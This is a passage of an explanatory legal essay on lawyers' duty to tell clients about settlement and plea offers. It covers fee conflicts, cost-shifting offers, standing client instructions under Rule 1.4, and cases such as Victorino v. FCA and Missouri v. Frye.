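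The study also leaves out every case that settled, and Kiser and colleagues caution that the results may not explain anything about those cases. Its source relied on lawyers who volunteered reports of their cases.

Neither group of researchers asked whether the lawyers had told their clients about the offers, so neither measured the harm that withholding does. Their findings suggest an objection to the rule, since a client usually hears her lawyer's overconfident estimate along with the offer and may refuse it just as the lawyer would have. But a client who knows about an offer can seek an outside opinion on it, as Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues recommend lawyers do with their cases. The opponent's figure is also some evidence of what the claim is worth, from someone with a different bias.

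### The lawyer's fee

Sometimes an offer is worthless mainly to the lawyer. Hendlin's *A Lawyer's Ethical Obligation to Convey Settlement Offers* describes the case in California's Formal Opinion 2009-176. A client had sued under a fee-shifting statute, which lets the winning side claim its lawyer's fees from the loser. The fee agreement gave the lawyer either a third of the recovery or the statutory fee, whichever was greater. The defendant offered $20,000 on condition that the client waive the statutory fee. The lawyer had already put in time worth $100,000 and would have received a third of the settlement, less than $7,000.

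The State Bar's ethics committee recognized that the lawyer would do better by continuing the case in the hope of winning. It concluded that she still had to report the offer and complete the settlement if the client wanted it, because she "may not veto a settlement that Client wishes to accept". It also found that the defence lawyer did nothing unethical by conveying the offer.

This is hard on lawyers whose clients can't pay them. If defendants can regularly buy cheap settlements with fee waivers, fewer lawyers may take civil rights or employment cases. Lawyers can reduce the risk through the fee agreement, and Hendlin mentions one possible term, a reasonable hourly rate due when the case ends. An earlier California opinion, 1989-114, advises lawyers to discuss fee waivers with the client at the outset.

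But the fee agreement cannot give the lawyer a veto. *Self-Serving Retainer Agreement Leads to Attorney Withdrawal* describes a case in which a court relied on Opinion 2009-176 to criticize an agreement that let the lawyer reject a settlement because the fees were too low. The New York Legal Ethics Reporter cites a 1994 New York County opinion that also bars agreements requiring the lawyer's consent to any settlement.

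Reporting the offer does not remove the conflict, because the lawyer still has to advise the client whether to accept. Under the Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion 2102* (2005), a lawyer whose financial interest may materially limit that advice must also satisfy the rule on conflicts of interest. In California, satisfying that rule means getting the client's informed written consent.

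An ordinary contingent fee creates a less obvious conflict. Suppose the lawyer in the $200,000 claim receives a third of whatever the client recovers, and the client pays the $30,000 of further expenses. The client's break-even chance of winning rises from 35% to 42.5%, because she keeps only two thirds of any award but still pays all the expenses. The lawyer would earn about $13,300 from the settlement and $66,700 from a win, so a lawyer with time to spare does better on average at trial if the chance of winning is above 20%. If the trial would take up time worth $20,000, the lawyer's break-even chance is 50%.

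If the chance of winning is 30%, the client should avoid trial, but a lawyer with few other clients gains from one and has a motive to keep quiet about the offer. If the chance is 45%, the client would do better on average to refuse the offer, but a busy lawyer gains from settling and will report it readily, perhaps too enthusiastically.

Contingent-fee lawyers may also be worse at judging their chances. Kiser and colleagues cite an unpublished 1998 manuscript by Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and Loftus, in which these lawyers were as confident as others but won only 42% of their cases, compared with 56% overall. In Kiser's own data, plaintiffs made errors in 81% of medical malpractice cases, where contingent fees are common, and in 44% of contract cases, where they are not. But malpractice claims are also hard to win, so the fee arrangement may explain only part of the difference, or none.

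### Offers that are costly to refuse

Refusing some offers can leave a client worse off than if the other side had never made them. Rule 68 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party defending against a claim make a formal offer of judgment. A plaintiff who turns it down and then wins a judgment that is no better must pay the costs incurred after the offer. Under California's section 998, which either side can use, a party who refuses an offer and does worse at trial may owe, besides court costs, the opponent's expert witness fees and, in personal injury cases, interest from the date of the offer.

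Suppose that the $40,000 offer is a section 998 offer, and that the claimant would owe an extra $20,000 for the defendant's experts if she lost. On average a trial is now worth:

$200,000 × p − $30,000 − $20,000 × (1 − p)

This exceeds $40,000 only if her chance of winning is above about 41%. If her lawyer didn't pass on the offer, she is running a $20,000 risk that she never agreed to. Even a client who would have refused the offer could use the information to cut her losses later, or to reply with a section 998 offer of her own that puts the defendant at a similar risk.

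In the cases that Kiser and colleagues studied, recipients of section 998 offers did badly at trial. Where only the defendant had served one, plaintiffs did no better than the defendant's last offer in 83.1% of cases, compared with 61.3% where neither side had. Where only the plaintiff had served one, defendants did no better than the plaintiff's last demand in 46.3% of cases, compared with 22.4% where neither side had. The researchers wonder whether the threat of costs encourages the recipient to gamble. Parties with strong cases may also be more likely to make these offers. Either way, a lawyer has reason to hesitate before dismissing such an offer as worthless.

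### The case for screening

A conscientious lawyer can have good reasons for wanting to keep an offer from a client. The New York Legal Ethics Reporter describes an injured plaintiff who is poor or uneducated and needs money immediately for living and medical expenses. The defendant offers far less than the claim is worth, but more than the plaintiff has ever dreamed of, and the lawyer fears that the plaintiff will accept against all advice. If the offer were $40,000 and the plaintiff had a 75% chance of winning $200,000 at a trial costing $30,000, going to trial would be worth $120,000 on average, three times the offer. The defendant is counting on the plaintiff's desperation, and the lawyer could prevent a serious mistake by not mentioning the offer for a few months.

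Screening out worthless offers would also save time and attention. Somebody has to read each offer, explain it and answer the client's questions, perhaps at an hourly rate. A client recovering from an injury may find every insultingly low offer distressing, and after ten of them she may not read the eleventh carefully, even if it is serious.

Other offers are tactical. Before a court certifies a class action, which allows it to proceed on behalf of the whole group, the defendant can make a Rule 68 offer to the named plaintiff alone. Starcher (2016) explains that the threat of costs presses that plaintiff to settle, which lets the defendant "pick off" the person bringing the case. insideARM reports that in *Davis v. Post University* (2019), the plaintiff asked a federal court in Florida to disallow such an offer. The court recognized that the offer put the class's lawyers in a difficult position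 but let it stand. A lawyer may feel justified in ignoring these offers if the courts won't stop them.

These are good arguments for advising a client to refuse, and the lawyer may do so as forcefully as the facts allow. The lawyer can tell the injured plaintiff that a jury would probably award five times as much and that the defendant is relying on the unpaid rent. But a client who knows about the offer may still make the right choice if the lawyer's advice is mistaken, whereas nobody can correct a lawyer's mistake in withholding it.

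Poor clients are also the most likely to have good reason to accept a low offer. Under the earlier assumption about wealth, a claimant who has $31,000 and would be left with $1,000 if she lost should take the $40,000 unless her chance of winning is above about 80%. If she accepts when her chance is 75%, she avoids a one-in-four chance of ruin, though her lawyer may think she has thrown away $80,000 in expected value.

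The duty to report every offer will sometimes lead to a bad settlement that a silent lawyer would have prevented. But if lawyers could withhold offers, overconfident lawyers and those protecting a fee could do so too, and their clients couldn't tell them from conscientious ones. A better argument against the duty is that reporting every offer takes up too much of the client's attention, at least when the changes are small and repeated. The client can solve that problem by deciding in advance which offers she doesn't need to hear about and instructing the lawyer accordingly.

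### *Victorino v. FCA*

In *Victorino et al v. FCA US LLC* (2017), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, lawyers for two car owners tried to justify withholding a tactical offer. Carlos Victorino and Adam Tavitian had sued the carmaker FCA on behalf of a proposed class over failing clutches in the Dodge Dart. On 13 February 2017, FCA's lawyer emailed their lawyers an offer of $10,000 each for Victorino, Tavitian and two plaintiffs the same lawyers represented in a separate suit, on the condition that all four accept. The plaintiffs' lawyers had demanded $10,000 for an individual settlement in the other suit. They never replied, and FCA withdrew the offer on 10 March. In April, Victorino and Tavitian testified that they had not known about it.

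FCA asked the court not to certify the class, arguing that lawyers who had hidden an offer would not represent a class properly. The lawyers answered that they had no duty to report this one. They said that the offer's condition made it invalid under section 998, that both plaintiffs had testified they would have refused it, and that FCA had made the offer to create a conflict between their clients.

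Judge Gonzalo Curiel disagreed. Nothing indicated that FCA had made the offer under section 998, and he had seen no authority limiting the duty to report to valid offers. Even if the offer was invalid or created a conflict, the decision belonged to the client.

He did not separately discuss the plaintiffs' testimony that they would have refused the offer, but it is weak support for their lawyers. The plaintiffs testified after the offer was no longer open, while the same lawyers were still handling their case. Their testimony also can't show that the lawyers knew in February that they would refuse, because the lawyers had not asked them.

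The complaint about tactics was stronger. An offer that all four clients must accept gives each of them a reason to pressure the others, and a lawyer who represents all four will find it hard to advise any of them. But that conflict arose when the email arrived, whether or not the clients knew about the offer, and clients whose lawyer has a new conflict need more information than usual.

Withholding the offer gave FCA a new argument against class certification, so it did not even defeat the tactic. Judge Curiel found that the lawyers had acted contrary to California's rule and that this raised a question about their integrity. He denied FCA's motion because the lawyers had reasons, "albeit incorrect", for their silence, and he could not find "serious doubt" about their trustworthiness. FCA could raise the matter again when the plaintiffs applied for certification.

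He compared two earlier cases in which withheld offers had contributed to a refusal to certify a class. In *Byes v. Telecheck* (1997), the lawyer argued that the offer was too small to report. The court held that class counsel must give the named plaintiff enough information to take part intelligently in settlement talks, whatever counsel thinks of the amount. In *Kulig v. Midland Funding* (2014), the lawyer saw no point in mentioning offers before the defendant provided the information he needed to evaluate them, but he could have told the client about the offers and explained that he could not yet evaluate them.

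In *Abraham v. Volkswagen* (1991), quoted in the New York Legal Ethics Reporter, a lawyer rejected offers to settle with the named plaintiffs separately from the class. He did not tell his clients about the offers, on the ground that accepting them would have violated the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The court said he had every right, and perhaps an obligation, to remind the named plaintiffs of their duty to the class and to explain the advantages and disadvantages of refusing. But it said he did not have "the authority to decide for himself" whether the offers were proper or substantial, and then to reject them before his clients knew they existed.

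## When a client's standing instructions excuse the lawyer

A client who doesn't want to hear about every low offer can give a standing instruction, telling her lawyer in advance which offers to accept, refuse or report. Comment 2 to Model Rule 1.4 excuses the lawyer from reporting an offer if the client has already indicated that it will be acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorized the lawyer to accept or reject it. It is often hard to tell whether an instruction falls within these exceptions, because the client usually gave it before she knew the terms of the offer or how the case would look when the offer came.

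Suppose a woman injured in a car crash tells her lawyer in January, "I won't take anything under $100,000." Her case depends on an eyewitness who says the other driver ran a red light. In May the opposing lawyer takes the eyewitness's deposition, which is sworn testimony given before trial, and the eyewitness admits he was looking at his phone. A week later the other driver's insurer offers $85,000 in writing. Her lawyer hasn't yet told her about the deposition.

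### What Comment 2 excuses

Read literally, Comment 2 lets the lawyer refuse the $85,000 offer without telling the client, because she has "previously indicated" that anything below $100,000 will be unacceptable. The comment does not require that her instruction be recent or in writing, or that she knew much about her case when she gave it.

But the exceptions illustrate a more general requirement in the sentence just before them, as published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes. A lawyer must consult the client before acting on a decision that belongs to the client, unless earlier discussions "have resolved what action the client wants the lawyer to take". In January, the client and her lawyer resolved what she wanted to do if there was a good eyewitness, but they never discussed what to do without one.

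Comment 3 also requires a lawyer to report "significant developments affecting the timing or the substance of the representation," and the loss of the main witness is one whether or not an offer follows. If the lawyer had called the client after the deposition, she could have confirmed her minimum or lowered it before the offer arrived. A lawyer who did not tell her about the deposition is relying on an answer she had no reason to reconsider.

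A lawyer also can't treat a stated minimum as permission to use their own judgement. A client who says "nothing under $100,000" has given the lawyer an answer to deliver, while one who says "get what you can, but use your judgement below $100,000" has left part of the decision to the lawyer. The woman in the example gave only the first kind of instruction, so her lawyer can't defend the silence by arguing that $85,000 was a poor offer.

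Kentucky's version of Comment 2, quoted in Lawyers Mutual of Kentucky's *The Risk Manager* (2017), replaces "indicated" with "communicated to the lawyer". This leaves less room for a lawyer to infer a refusal from a client's general attitude or from something her husband said. The change doesn't affect the $85,000 offer, because the client told the lawyer her minimum directly.

### The older wording in Kansas and North Dakota

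Kansas and North Dakota keep an earlier version of the comment to Rule 1.4. Under it, a lawyer "should" promptly inform the client of an offer unless prior discussions "have left it clear that the proposal will be unacceptable". Because "should" is weaker than the current "must", a lawyer might argue that reporting an offer is good practice rather than a duty.

The older exception is narrower and covers only unacceptable proposals, so a lawyer who receives an offer the client would plainly welcome should still tell her about it. Under the older comment, the client should also be kept advised "even when a client delegates authority to the lawyer". The current comment omits that sentence, but Rule 1.4(a)(3) still requires the lawyer to keep the client reasonably informed.

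The older wording arguably protects the injured woman better than the current one. Under it, the lawyer's excuse depends on whether the discussions left her answer clear, and after the deposition her answer to $85,000 is no longer clear. If the witness had done well at the deposition, a lawyer in Kansas could reasonably have relied on what she said in January.

### Rules without the exception

The District of Columbia's Rule 1.4(c), as the D.C. Bar publishes it, requires the lawyer to report the substance of any settlement or plea offer. Neither the rule nor its comments make an exception for offers the client has accepted or rejected in advance. A D.C. lawyer would have to report the $85,000 offer even if the witness had been excellent.

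The D.C. comments entitle a client to whatever information she wants "unless the client expressly consents not to have certain information passed on". A client might therefore ask not to hear about offers below $100,000, though it is uncertain whether a comment can qualify the rule's "shall". In any case, the woman has not asked for this. She has told the lawyer how she would answer a low offer, but she may still want to know that one has arrived, if only to judge how the insurer sees her case.

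Michigan's Rule 1.4(a) leads to the same result because it requires notice of all settlement offers. The 1988 opinion of the New York County Lawyers' Association does too, as it has no exception for offers below a client's stated minimum. The opinion is less strict about delegation. It says a lawyer has no right to reject a settlement "absent the client's authorization", which implies that a client can grant that right. But it does not excuse a lawyer who has that authority from reporting the offer.

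An earlier California rules commission drafted a comment excusing lawyers from reporting a written civil offer if the client had already answered it or delegated the answer, but California left this exception out. It was apparently meant to apply only where circumstances had not changed, although the printed draft omits the word "no" before "change".

Kornberg and colleagues rejected this exception in 2015. They imagined a client who would "never settle for a penny less than $500,000" and then learned that the defendant had no assets and only $250,000 of liability insurance. She might then want to demand the full $250,000 and claim the rest from her own insurance against underinsured drivers. Bob Kehr defended the earlier approach in the emails published by the State Bar of California. Under that approach, a lawyer need not report an offer the client has already rejected unless circumstances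 have changed.

Kehr's condition is sensible, but the lawyer has to decide whether circumstances have changed, and a lawyer who doesn't see why a development matters won't report the offer. California's rule, which Bradford & Barthel quote, has no exception for prior instructions, so the lawyer must report the written $85,000 offer whatever the client said in January. The lawyer would surely also have to report the offer if the insurer had made it by telephone, because a new figure just after the main witness has failed is a significant development, even on Kehr's view.

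### Authority to settle in advance

Some clients want their lawyer to be able to accept a good offer immediately. The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 760* allows a lawyer to settle under a client's power of attorney only with "explicit instructions", given after the two have discussed the merits of the case, the client's willingness to settle and the terms she would accept. A general authorization that she signed with the fee agreement, before the lawyer had looked into the case, would not be enough.

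The client must also be able to revoke the lawyer's authority. The opinion quotes the Restatement, an influential summary of the law governing lawyers, under which a client may revoke the authority "regardless of any contrary contract with a lawyer". Under an ABA opinion that Minnesota Lawyer (2026) covered, a lawyer likewise may not force a client to accept a settlement the lawyer recommends or to reject one the lawyer dislikes. The Supreme Court of Missouri (*In re*, 2009) disciplined Larry Coleman, a lawyer who had accepted a settlement in a wrongful death case without his client's consent. When she refused to settle, he asked the trial court to enforce the agreement anyway.

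The right to revoke is of little use to a client who doesn't know anything has changed. California's Formal Opinion 2002-160, reproduced in Ezel's *CABAR 2002*, deals with an extreme case of this problem. A client hired a lawyer to collect unpaid medical claims for a 25% fee and authorized her in writing to accept two thirds or more of any claim. He told her not to sue without further permission, and then disappeared. Some debtors offered two thirds and others half.

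The ethics committee did not allow the lawyer to accept half, even if the claims would soon be too old to sue on. The offers of two thirds were within her authority only if their other terms matched what the client had approved, so payment by instalments or an unusual release might put them outside it. Even if the terms matched, she had to consider bargaining for more, partly because debtors might learn that this client accepted every such offer. Ordinarily, she also had to consider telling the client about changes in the law, or information about a claim's strength or the chance of collecting it, if these might affect his authorization.

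By that reasoning, a lawyer with authority to reject everything under $100,000 should tell the injured woman the bad news about her witness, because it gives her a reason to reconsider refusing lower offers. Good news matters in the same way when the instruction is to accept. If she had authorized her lawyer to accept $100,000 and a video then turned up showing the other driver running the light, she would want to hear about it before the lawyer settled.

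A client's standing instructions do not excuse the lawyer when an opponent offers one settlement to several of the lawyer's clients. Hinshaw's *City of New York Bar Issues Formal Opinion* (2010) reports that the city's bar association joined the majority of jurisdictions in holding that no client can waive the right to approve such a settlement.

### Specific instructions and stale ones

A client who tells her lawyer to accept "nothing under $100,000" might mean before or after the lawyer's fee, and she might accept $85,000 if the insurer also paid her medical bills. An instruction is specific enough if the lawyer can tell from the client's words, without guessing at her priorities, whether it covers the whole offer.

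The client also has to know the terms of the offer she is answering. In a Georgia case on FindLaw, the credit bureau Trans Union offered $7,000 to settle a lawsuit. The client's lawyer, Adams, told her only that he had an offer that would give her $1,500, and she agreed to accept if that was all Trans Union offered. She learned the total when she came to sign the release, so her agreement, though specific, was to a different offer from the one Trans Union had made.

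An instruction goes stale when the client's reasons for it no longer hold. Suppose the injured woman would receive $200,000 if she won, a trial would cost her $20,000 either way, and in January her lawyer put her chance of winning at 60%. A trial was then worth on average:

$200,000 × 0.60 − $20,000 = $100,000

If she set her minimum that way, it should fall as her chance of winning falls. At a 40% chance, a trial is worth $60,000 on average, $25,000 less than the insurer's $85,000 offer. The offer is worth more than a trial, on average, whenever her chance is below 52.5%.

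The client may have chosen the figure for another reason, such as to clear a $100,000 debt, and then the deposition might not change her answer. The lawyer can't know without asking her. If she hears about the deposition and still insists on $100,000, the lawyer can rely on that new instruction, at least under Comment 2.

The age of an instruction matters less than what has happened since the client gave it. An instruction may remain reliable for months if nothing happens in the case, but it can be out of date within hours if a witness does badly. The client's finances or health may also change without the lawyer hearing of it, so the lawyer would be wise to agree with the client on a date when the instruction lapses.

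### A defendant who says "no pleas"

Comment 2 applies the same exceptions to plea offers. Suppose a man charged with robbery tells his lawyer at their first meeting, "No pleas." His alibi witness later withdraws her story, and the prosecutor offers a plea to a misdemeanor (a less serious crime) with six months in jail. Read literally, the current comment might excuse the lawyer from telling him, but that first conversation can't have settled what he would do without an alibi. The older wording probably would not excuse the lawyer, because it is hardly clear that the man would refuse so light a sentence. The D.C., Michigan and California rules require the lawyer to report the offer, as does the New York County opinion, which covers criminal cases too. Even California's abandoned exception covered only civil cases.

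"No pleas" is also vaguer than a minimum figure. The man may mean that he is innocent and will never admit otherwise, or that he won't accept ten years in prison, or only that he doesn't yet trust the lawyer enough to discuss a plea.

The Constitution leaves some room to argue for exceptions. *Missouri v. Frye*, as quoted in the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, requires defence lawyers to communicate formal offers "as a general rule", and the Supreme Court did not explore possible exceptions. In *Burt v. Titlow* (2013), however, the Court wrote that a defendant's claim of innocence "does not relieve counsel of his normal responsibilities", though it may affect the lawyer's advice. In Hall Approved's *United States v. Rolando Stockton*, the defendant insisted that he was not guilty, and his lawyer told him the plea offers were good but did not urge him to accept.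 The appeals court found nothing deficient in that. Stockton's claim of innocence helped to justify the milder advice, but his lawyer had still told him about the offers.

In *People v Bentley*, Goldberg (2014) considered a complaint that a lawyer had treated a client's attitude as a refusal. Jason Bentley was serving 35 years to life for murder and assault. He said his lawyer, George Sheinberg, had turned down a ten-year offer without asking him and later explained that Bentley had never shown any interest in pleas. Sheinberg remembered almost nothing about the case, but testified that in 50 years he had never rejected a plea offer without first speaking to the client. According to the 1998 transcript, he also told the court that he had discussed the offer with Bentley "at length".

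Goldberg, who had been the trial judge, believed Sheinberg, so the decision doesn't settle whether a client's lack of interest in pleas could excuse a lawyer for not conveying an offer. But Goldberg thought Sheinberg would have risked the court's "wrath" and possible discipline by rejecting the offer without discussing it. The offer came two weeks after a jury had failed to agree on a verdict for Bentley's co-defendant, whom another jury acquitted that October. Goldberg thought these events might explain why Bentley preferred a trial. They also show how quickly a plea can become more or less attractive.

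A lawyer's later account of what the client wanted may be mistaken or incomplete. In *Young v. United States of America* (Justia), the defence lawyer testified that his client would never have considered a plea, but the client said he had maintained his innocence only because he had no choice without a guilty plea.

A defendant who rejects most plea offers may also have terms he would accept. In August 2012 a West Virginia defendant named Walters asked the trial court to replace his lawyer, Stanley. According to the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals (2017), Walters complained in his motion that Stanley "never mentioned a plea deal back in March". In Justia's *Walters v. Martin* (2021), Stanley said Walters had not responded to a July offer because Walters would plead guilty only to a misdemeanor, with a year in jail and restitution. Walters eventually pleaded guilty with a new lawyer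 and received 43 to 65 years.

Stanley's explanation does not establish that Walters had already set those terms in March. The terms were also a proposal rather than a refusal to plead. An opinion in another case, *Woodard*, on FindLaw, treats a defendant's willingness to accept a misdemeanor as evidence that he would plead guilty in some circumstances.

The federal courts nevertheless denied Walters relief. A defendant's earlier attitude can defeat a later claim even if the lawyer was wrong to keep quiet. In *Merzbacher v. Shearin, et al* (Justia, 2013), a man convicted of child rape said that his lawyers had not told him about a plea offer. He lost because a state court had found it not reasonably probable that a plea would have resulted, and the federal court deferred to that finding. The finding concerned prejudice, not the lawyers' conduct, and a lawyer deciding whether to report an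 offer can't know how a court would later rule on prejudice.

### Decisions and earlier preferences

A client's instruction excuses the lawyer from conveying an offer before answering it if the client understood that offer, or a narrowly described kind of offer, told the lawyer how to answer it, and has learned of any important change since. "If they repeat the $85,000 this week, say no" qualifies if the client knows about the deposition. "Accept $100,000 in cash for an ordinary release" also qualifies if she gave the instruction after a proper discussion. The lawyer can rely on it until she revokes it or something happens that she would want to know about before accepting.

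A client may have said "nothing under $100,000" in January, when the case looked stronger and the figure was sound, or "no pleas" at a first meeting, before anyone had made an offer. The lawyer can use these instructions as a guide in negotiations, but should still report an offer when it comes. Where the rule has no exception, as in Michigan, the lawyer must report even an offer that the client has clearly decided to refuse. A client who finds the calls tiresome could ask for a short email instead.

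## Missouri v. Frye and plea offers that never reached the defendant

A criminal defendant who learns too late about a plea offer can argue that his lawyer's silence violated the Sixth Amendment and ask a court to undo his conviction. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that argument in *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), thirty years after lower courts began to accept it. Those courts seldom doubted that the lawyer had done wrong, but they disagreed about whether the error still mattered once the defendant had received a fair trial or pleaded guilty.

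### Lower courts before *Frye*

In June 1972 Dominick Caruso and Michael DeSanto went through Elizabeth, New Jersey, threatening and shooting black men they came across. DeSanto made a plea bargain and got 25 to 30 years. Caruso pleaded insanity at trial, and the jury convicted him on every charge, including murder. Under New Jersey law at the time, a murder conviction after a trial meant an automatic life sentence, while a defendant who pleaded guilty to murder could get less. Caruso later claimed that the prosecutor had offered to drop the other charges if he pleaded guilty to murder, and that his lawyers had never told him.

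The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit considered his claim in *U.S. ex rel. Caruso v. Zelinsky* (1982). It said that failing to tell a client about a plea bargain would ordinarily be "a gross deviation from accepted professional standards". New Jersey argued that Caruso had received a fair trial anyway. The court called this untenable, and it was right, because a fair trial could not give Caruso back the chance to avoid a mandatory life sentence. But the decision did not establish that his lawyers had withheld an offer. Caruso had produced six affidavits and the state none, but no court had held a hearing on whether the prosecutor ever made the offer.

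Four years later, another federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, adopted the same rule in *Johnson v. Duckworth* (1986) but excused the lawyer. Thomas Johnson was a minor when he shot his brother after an argument. Indiana prosecutors offered him a plea to voluntary manslaughter, with a recommended sentence of 15 years. His lawyer, Hamilton Carmouche, discussed the offer with Johnson, then 17, and his parents, but thought Johnson too young and unstable to decide. Johnson's father was adamantly against the deal, and Carmouche expected nothing worse than a manslaughter conviction at trial, so Carmouche turned it down. The jury convicted Johnson of murder, and he is recorded as serving 30 years.

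The court said that a defendant must ordinarily be told about the offer and take part in the decision. It excused Carmouche because Johnson had, by his own account, been "very confused", though it thought Carmouche should have tried to get a rational answer from him. Johnson also knew about the offer and did not object to its rejection until after the verdict, so the case is poor support for a lawyer who never tells the client about an offer.

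A footnote in *Johnson* questioned whether the defendant had shown that he would have accepted the plea offer, a problem that has defeated many later claims. Johnson argued that without Carmouche's interference he "would have been able" to plead guilty to manslaughter, not that he would have done so. He testified after his conviction that he had wanted the deal, but the court seriously doubted that this was enough without some sign of it from before the trial.

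Lawyers who deliberately withheld an offer or its terms often thought they were helping the client. According to a California opinion excerpted by Alexi, a legal research service, the lawyer in the Georgia case *Lloyd v. State* (1988) withheld a plea offer of voluntary manslaughter because he strongly believed that a jury would acquit his client of murder, but the jury convicted her. In *Turner v. Texas* (2001), the lawyer reported the offer but not its deadline because he thought the deadline would rush the client's decision. The Texas court held that the only reasonable strategy was to tell the client about the deadline in time.

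In *Frye v. State* (2010), the Missouri Court of Appeals discusses *Turner* and *Cottle* (1999), a Florida decision that was more generous to defendants than the Supreme Court would later be. The Florida court found "an inherent prejudice" in losing the chance to make an informed choice, whether or not the offer would have led to a completed bargain.

Missouri's appeals courts were divided. The court for the western part of the state had held that failing to pass on a plea offer is ordinarily deficient performance. In 2011 the court for the southern part held that a defendant convicted at trial could not bring such a claim, because it had "nothing to do with whether the defendant's trial itself was fair". The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Alex M. Davis, Movant-Appellant v. State of Missouri-Respondent* (2016) quotes the 2011 ruling and confirms that *Frye* ended it.

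### How Galin Frye missed two offers

In August 2007 Missouri charged Galin Frye with driving while his licence was revoked. He had three misdemeanor convictions for the same offence, so prosecutors could charge this one as a felony, with a maximum of four years in prison. Frye told his lawyer that he could not attend a preliminary hearing on 9 November, and the court moved it to 4 January 2008.

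On 15 November the prosecutor wrote to Frye's lawyer offering two deals. If Frye pleaded guilty to the felony, the prosecutor would recommend a three-year sentence, leave probation to the judge, and ask for ten days of "shock" time in the county jail. Alternatively, the prosecutor would reduce the charge to a misdemeanor, which carried at most a year, and recommend 90 days in jail. The prosecutor wanted an answer by noon on 28 December.

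The lawyer's office stamped the letter as received on 19 November, and the lawyer read it and highlighted parts of it. He had Frye's address in St. Louis, but his file contained no letter to Frye about the offers, and he later testified that he could not remember whether he had told Frye about them. The offers expired on 28 December. Two days later, Frye was charged again with driving with a revoked license.

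The lawyer could not attend the hearing on 4 January, so he left a note for the colleague covering it. He wrote that the colleague "probably should" talk to Frye and that the prosecutor's recommendation was tagged in the file. The offers had expired a week before the hearing, and Frye testified that the colleague did not mention them either.

On 3 March Frye entered an open plea, pleading guilty to the felony without any agreement about the sentence. The prosecutor recommended the terms of the first November offer. On 5 May the judge instead sentenced Frye to three years in prison. Frye testified that he did not know about the November letter until a new lawyer sent him a copy in prison.

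The first Missouri court to hear Frye's complaint blamed him for failing to stay in touch with his lawyer. The Missouri Court of Appeals reversed that decision because there was no evidence that the lawyer had tried to reach him while the offers were open. The lawyer's notes recorded one failed call, on 28 January, a month after the offers expired. The same court had excused a lawyer in another case that year, but that lawyer had tried repeatedly to find the client.

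### Missouri's argument

Missouri's attorney general, Chris Koster, accepted at oral argument that the lawyer had breached a duty by not communicating the offer, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript in *Missouri v. Frye* (2011). He argued that the breach made no difference because Frye had later admitted his guilt in open court. By 3 March the November offers no longer existed, so Frye could choose only between a trial and an open plea, and he "chose not trial".

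Koster relied on *Hill v. Lockhart* (1985), in which a defendant said he had pleaded guilty on bad advice. The Court held that such a defendant must show that, with proper advice, he would have insisted on a trial. Frye did not claim this and could not have shown it, because he had always been willing to plead guilty, but he wanted to plead to the misdemeanor. If *Hill* were the only test, a lawyer could hide an excellent offer and the client would lose any claim by pleading guilty to something worse.

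Missouri had stronger arguments against having to reopen a conviction over a mistake that it neither made nor could have noticed. Nobody has a right to receive a plea offer, and a prosecutor cannot tell whether a defence lawyer has passed one on, because a lawyer's conversations with a client are privileged.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for a five-justice majority, conceded that these points had some force. But he noted that guilty pleas produced 94% of state convictions and an even larger share of federal ones. He reasoned that the right to a competent lawyer had to apply to plea negotiations because they were the critical point in the case for most defendants. The promise of a fair trial would help little if a defendant's lawyer had already lost him the best available bargain.

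### The holding and its limits

The Court held that "as a general rule" defence lawyers must communicate "formal offers" from the prosecution to accept a plea on terms "that may be favorable to the accused". Each qualification makes the constitutional duty narrower than the ethical one.

The opinion, as published by FindLaw, does not define "formal offer". Frye's case didn't require a definition, because the prosecutor had put the terms in writing with a fixed expiry date. The Court said that states could require all plea offers to be in writing, which suggests that some unwritten offers may count as formal. If a prosecutor remarks in a corridor, "I could probably live with two years," a lawyer in Michigan has to tell the client, because Michigan's rule covers all proposed plea bargains, but the remark might not be definite enough to support a claim under *Frye*.

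Elsewhere in the opinion, Justice Kennedy describes a favourable offer as one that may result in a lighter sentence, a conviction on lesser charges, or both. Given the word "may", a lawyer can't withhold an offer merely because he doubts its value. An offer to let the defendant plead guilty as charged and take the maximum sentence would fall outside this description. The lawyer would still have an ethical duty to report it, but a defendant who missed it would have trouble showing that he had lost anything.

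The Court did not decide what exceptions its general rule might have. An obvious candidate is a client who cannot be found, and *Johnson* suggests another for a client who is too confused to decide. In 2010, the Missouri court had relied on the state's version of Rule 1.4 to describe the lawyer's duty as "absolute", although even that court would excuse a lawyer whose client had made communication impossible.

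To support the holding, Justice Kennedy cited the ABA's recommendation that defence lawyers "promptly communicate and explain" all plea offers, though, as in *Strickland*, he treated professional standards only as guides. He declined to set detailed rules for how defence lawyers should bargain, because bargaining depends so much on personal style.

### The four things Frye had to show

Under *Frye*, a defendant who missed an offer must show a reasonable probability that he would have accepted it. If state law allowed the prosecutor to cancel the deal or the judge to refuse it, he must show a reasonable probability that neither would have done so. He must also show that the result would have been better for him, through a lesser charge or less prison time. At oral argument, Justice Stephen Breyer wondered whether defendants should have to meet a stricter standard, but the majority kept reasonable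 probability.

Frye easily met the first requirement. He testified that he would have taken the misdemeanor deal, and his later guilty plea to a more serious charge, with no promise about the sentence, supported that testimony. The Court warned that a later guilty plea will not always be enough. For example, a defendant might expect an acquittal in November, but plead guilty in March after the police find his fingerprints on the weapon in February. His plea wouldn't show whether he would have accepted an offer in November.

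The new charge of 30 December made it harder to show that the prosecutor would have kept to the deal. Koster said the prosecutor would have learned of the arrest and withdrawn the offer, and he put the chance of Frye getting the benefit of it at "almost nil". But Frye could have avoided this problem by pleading guilty before 30 December, and his lawyer had received the letter almost six weeks earlier. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought an earlier plea unlikely, because the parties usually wait for the next court date, which was 4 January. Koster called it "less than likely, but not impossible".

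The prosecutor's recommendation in March also casts some doubt on Koster's confidence. Frye had been facing the new charge for two months, yet the prosecutor recommended the same felony terms as in November. Perhaps the prosecutor hadn't heard about the charge, or perhaps it didn't matter much. Either way, it is hard to be sure that the prosecutor would have withdrawn the misdemeanor offer in early January. However, a prosecutor who knew about the charge might have been willing to repeat a felony recommendation but not to reduce a fifth such case to a misdemeanor.

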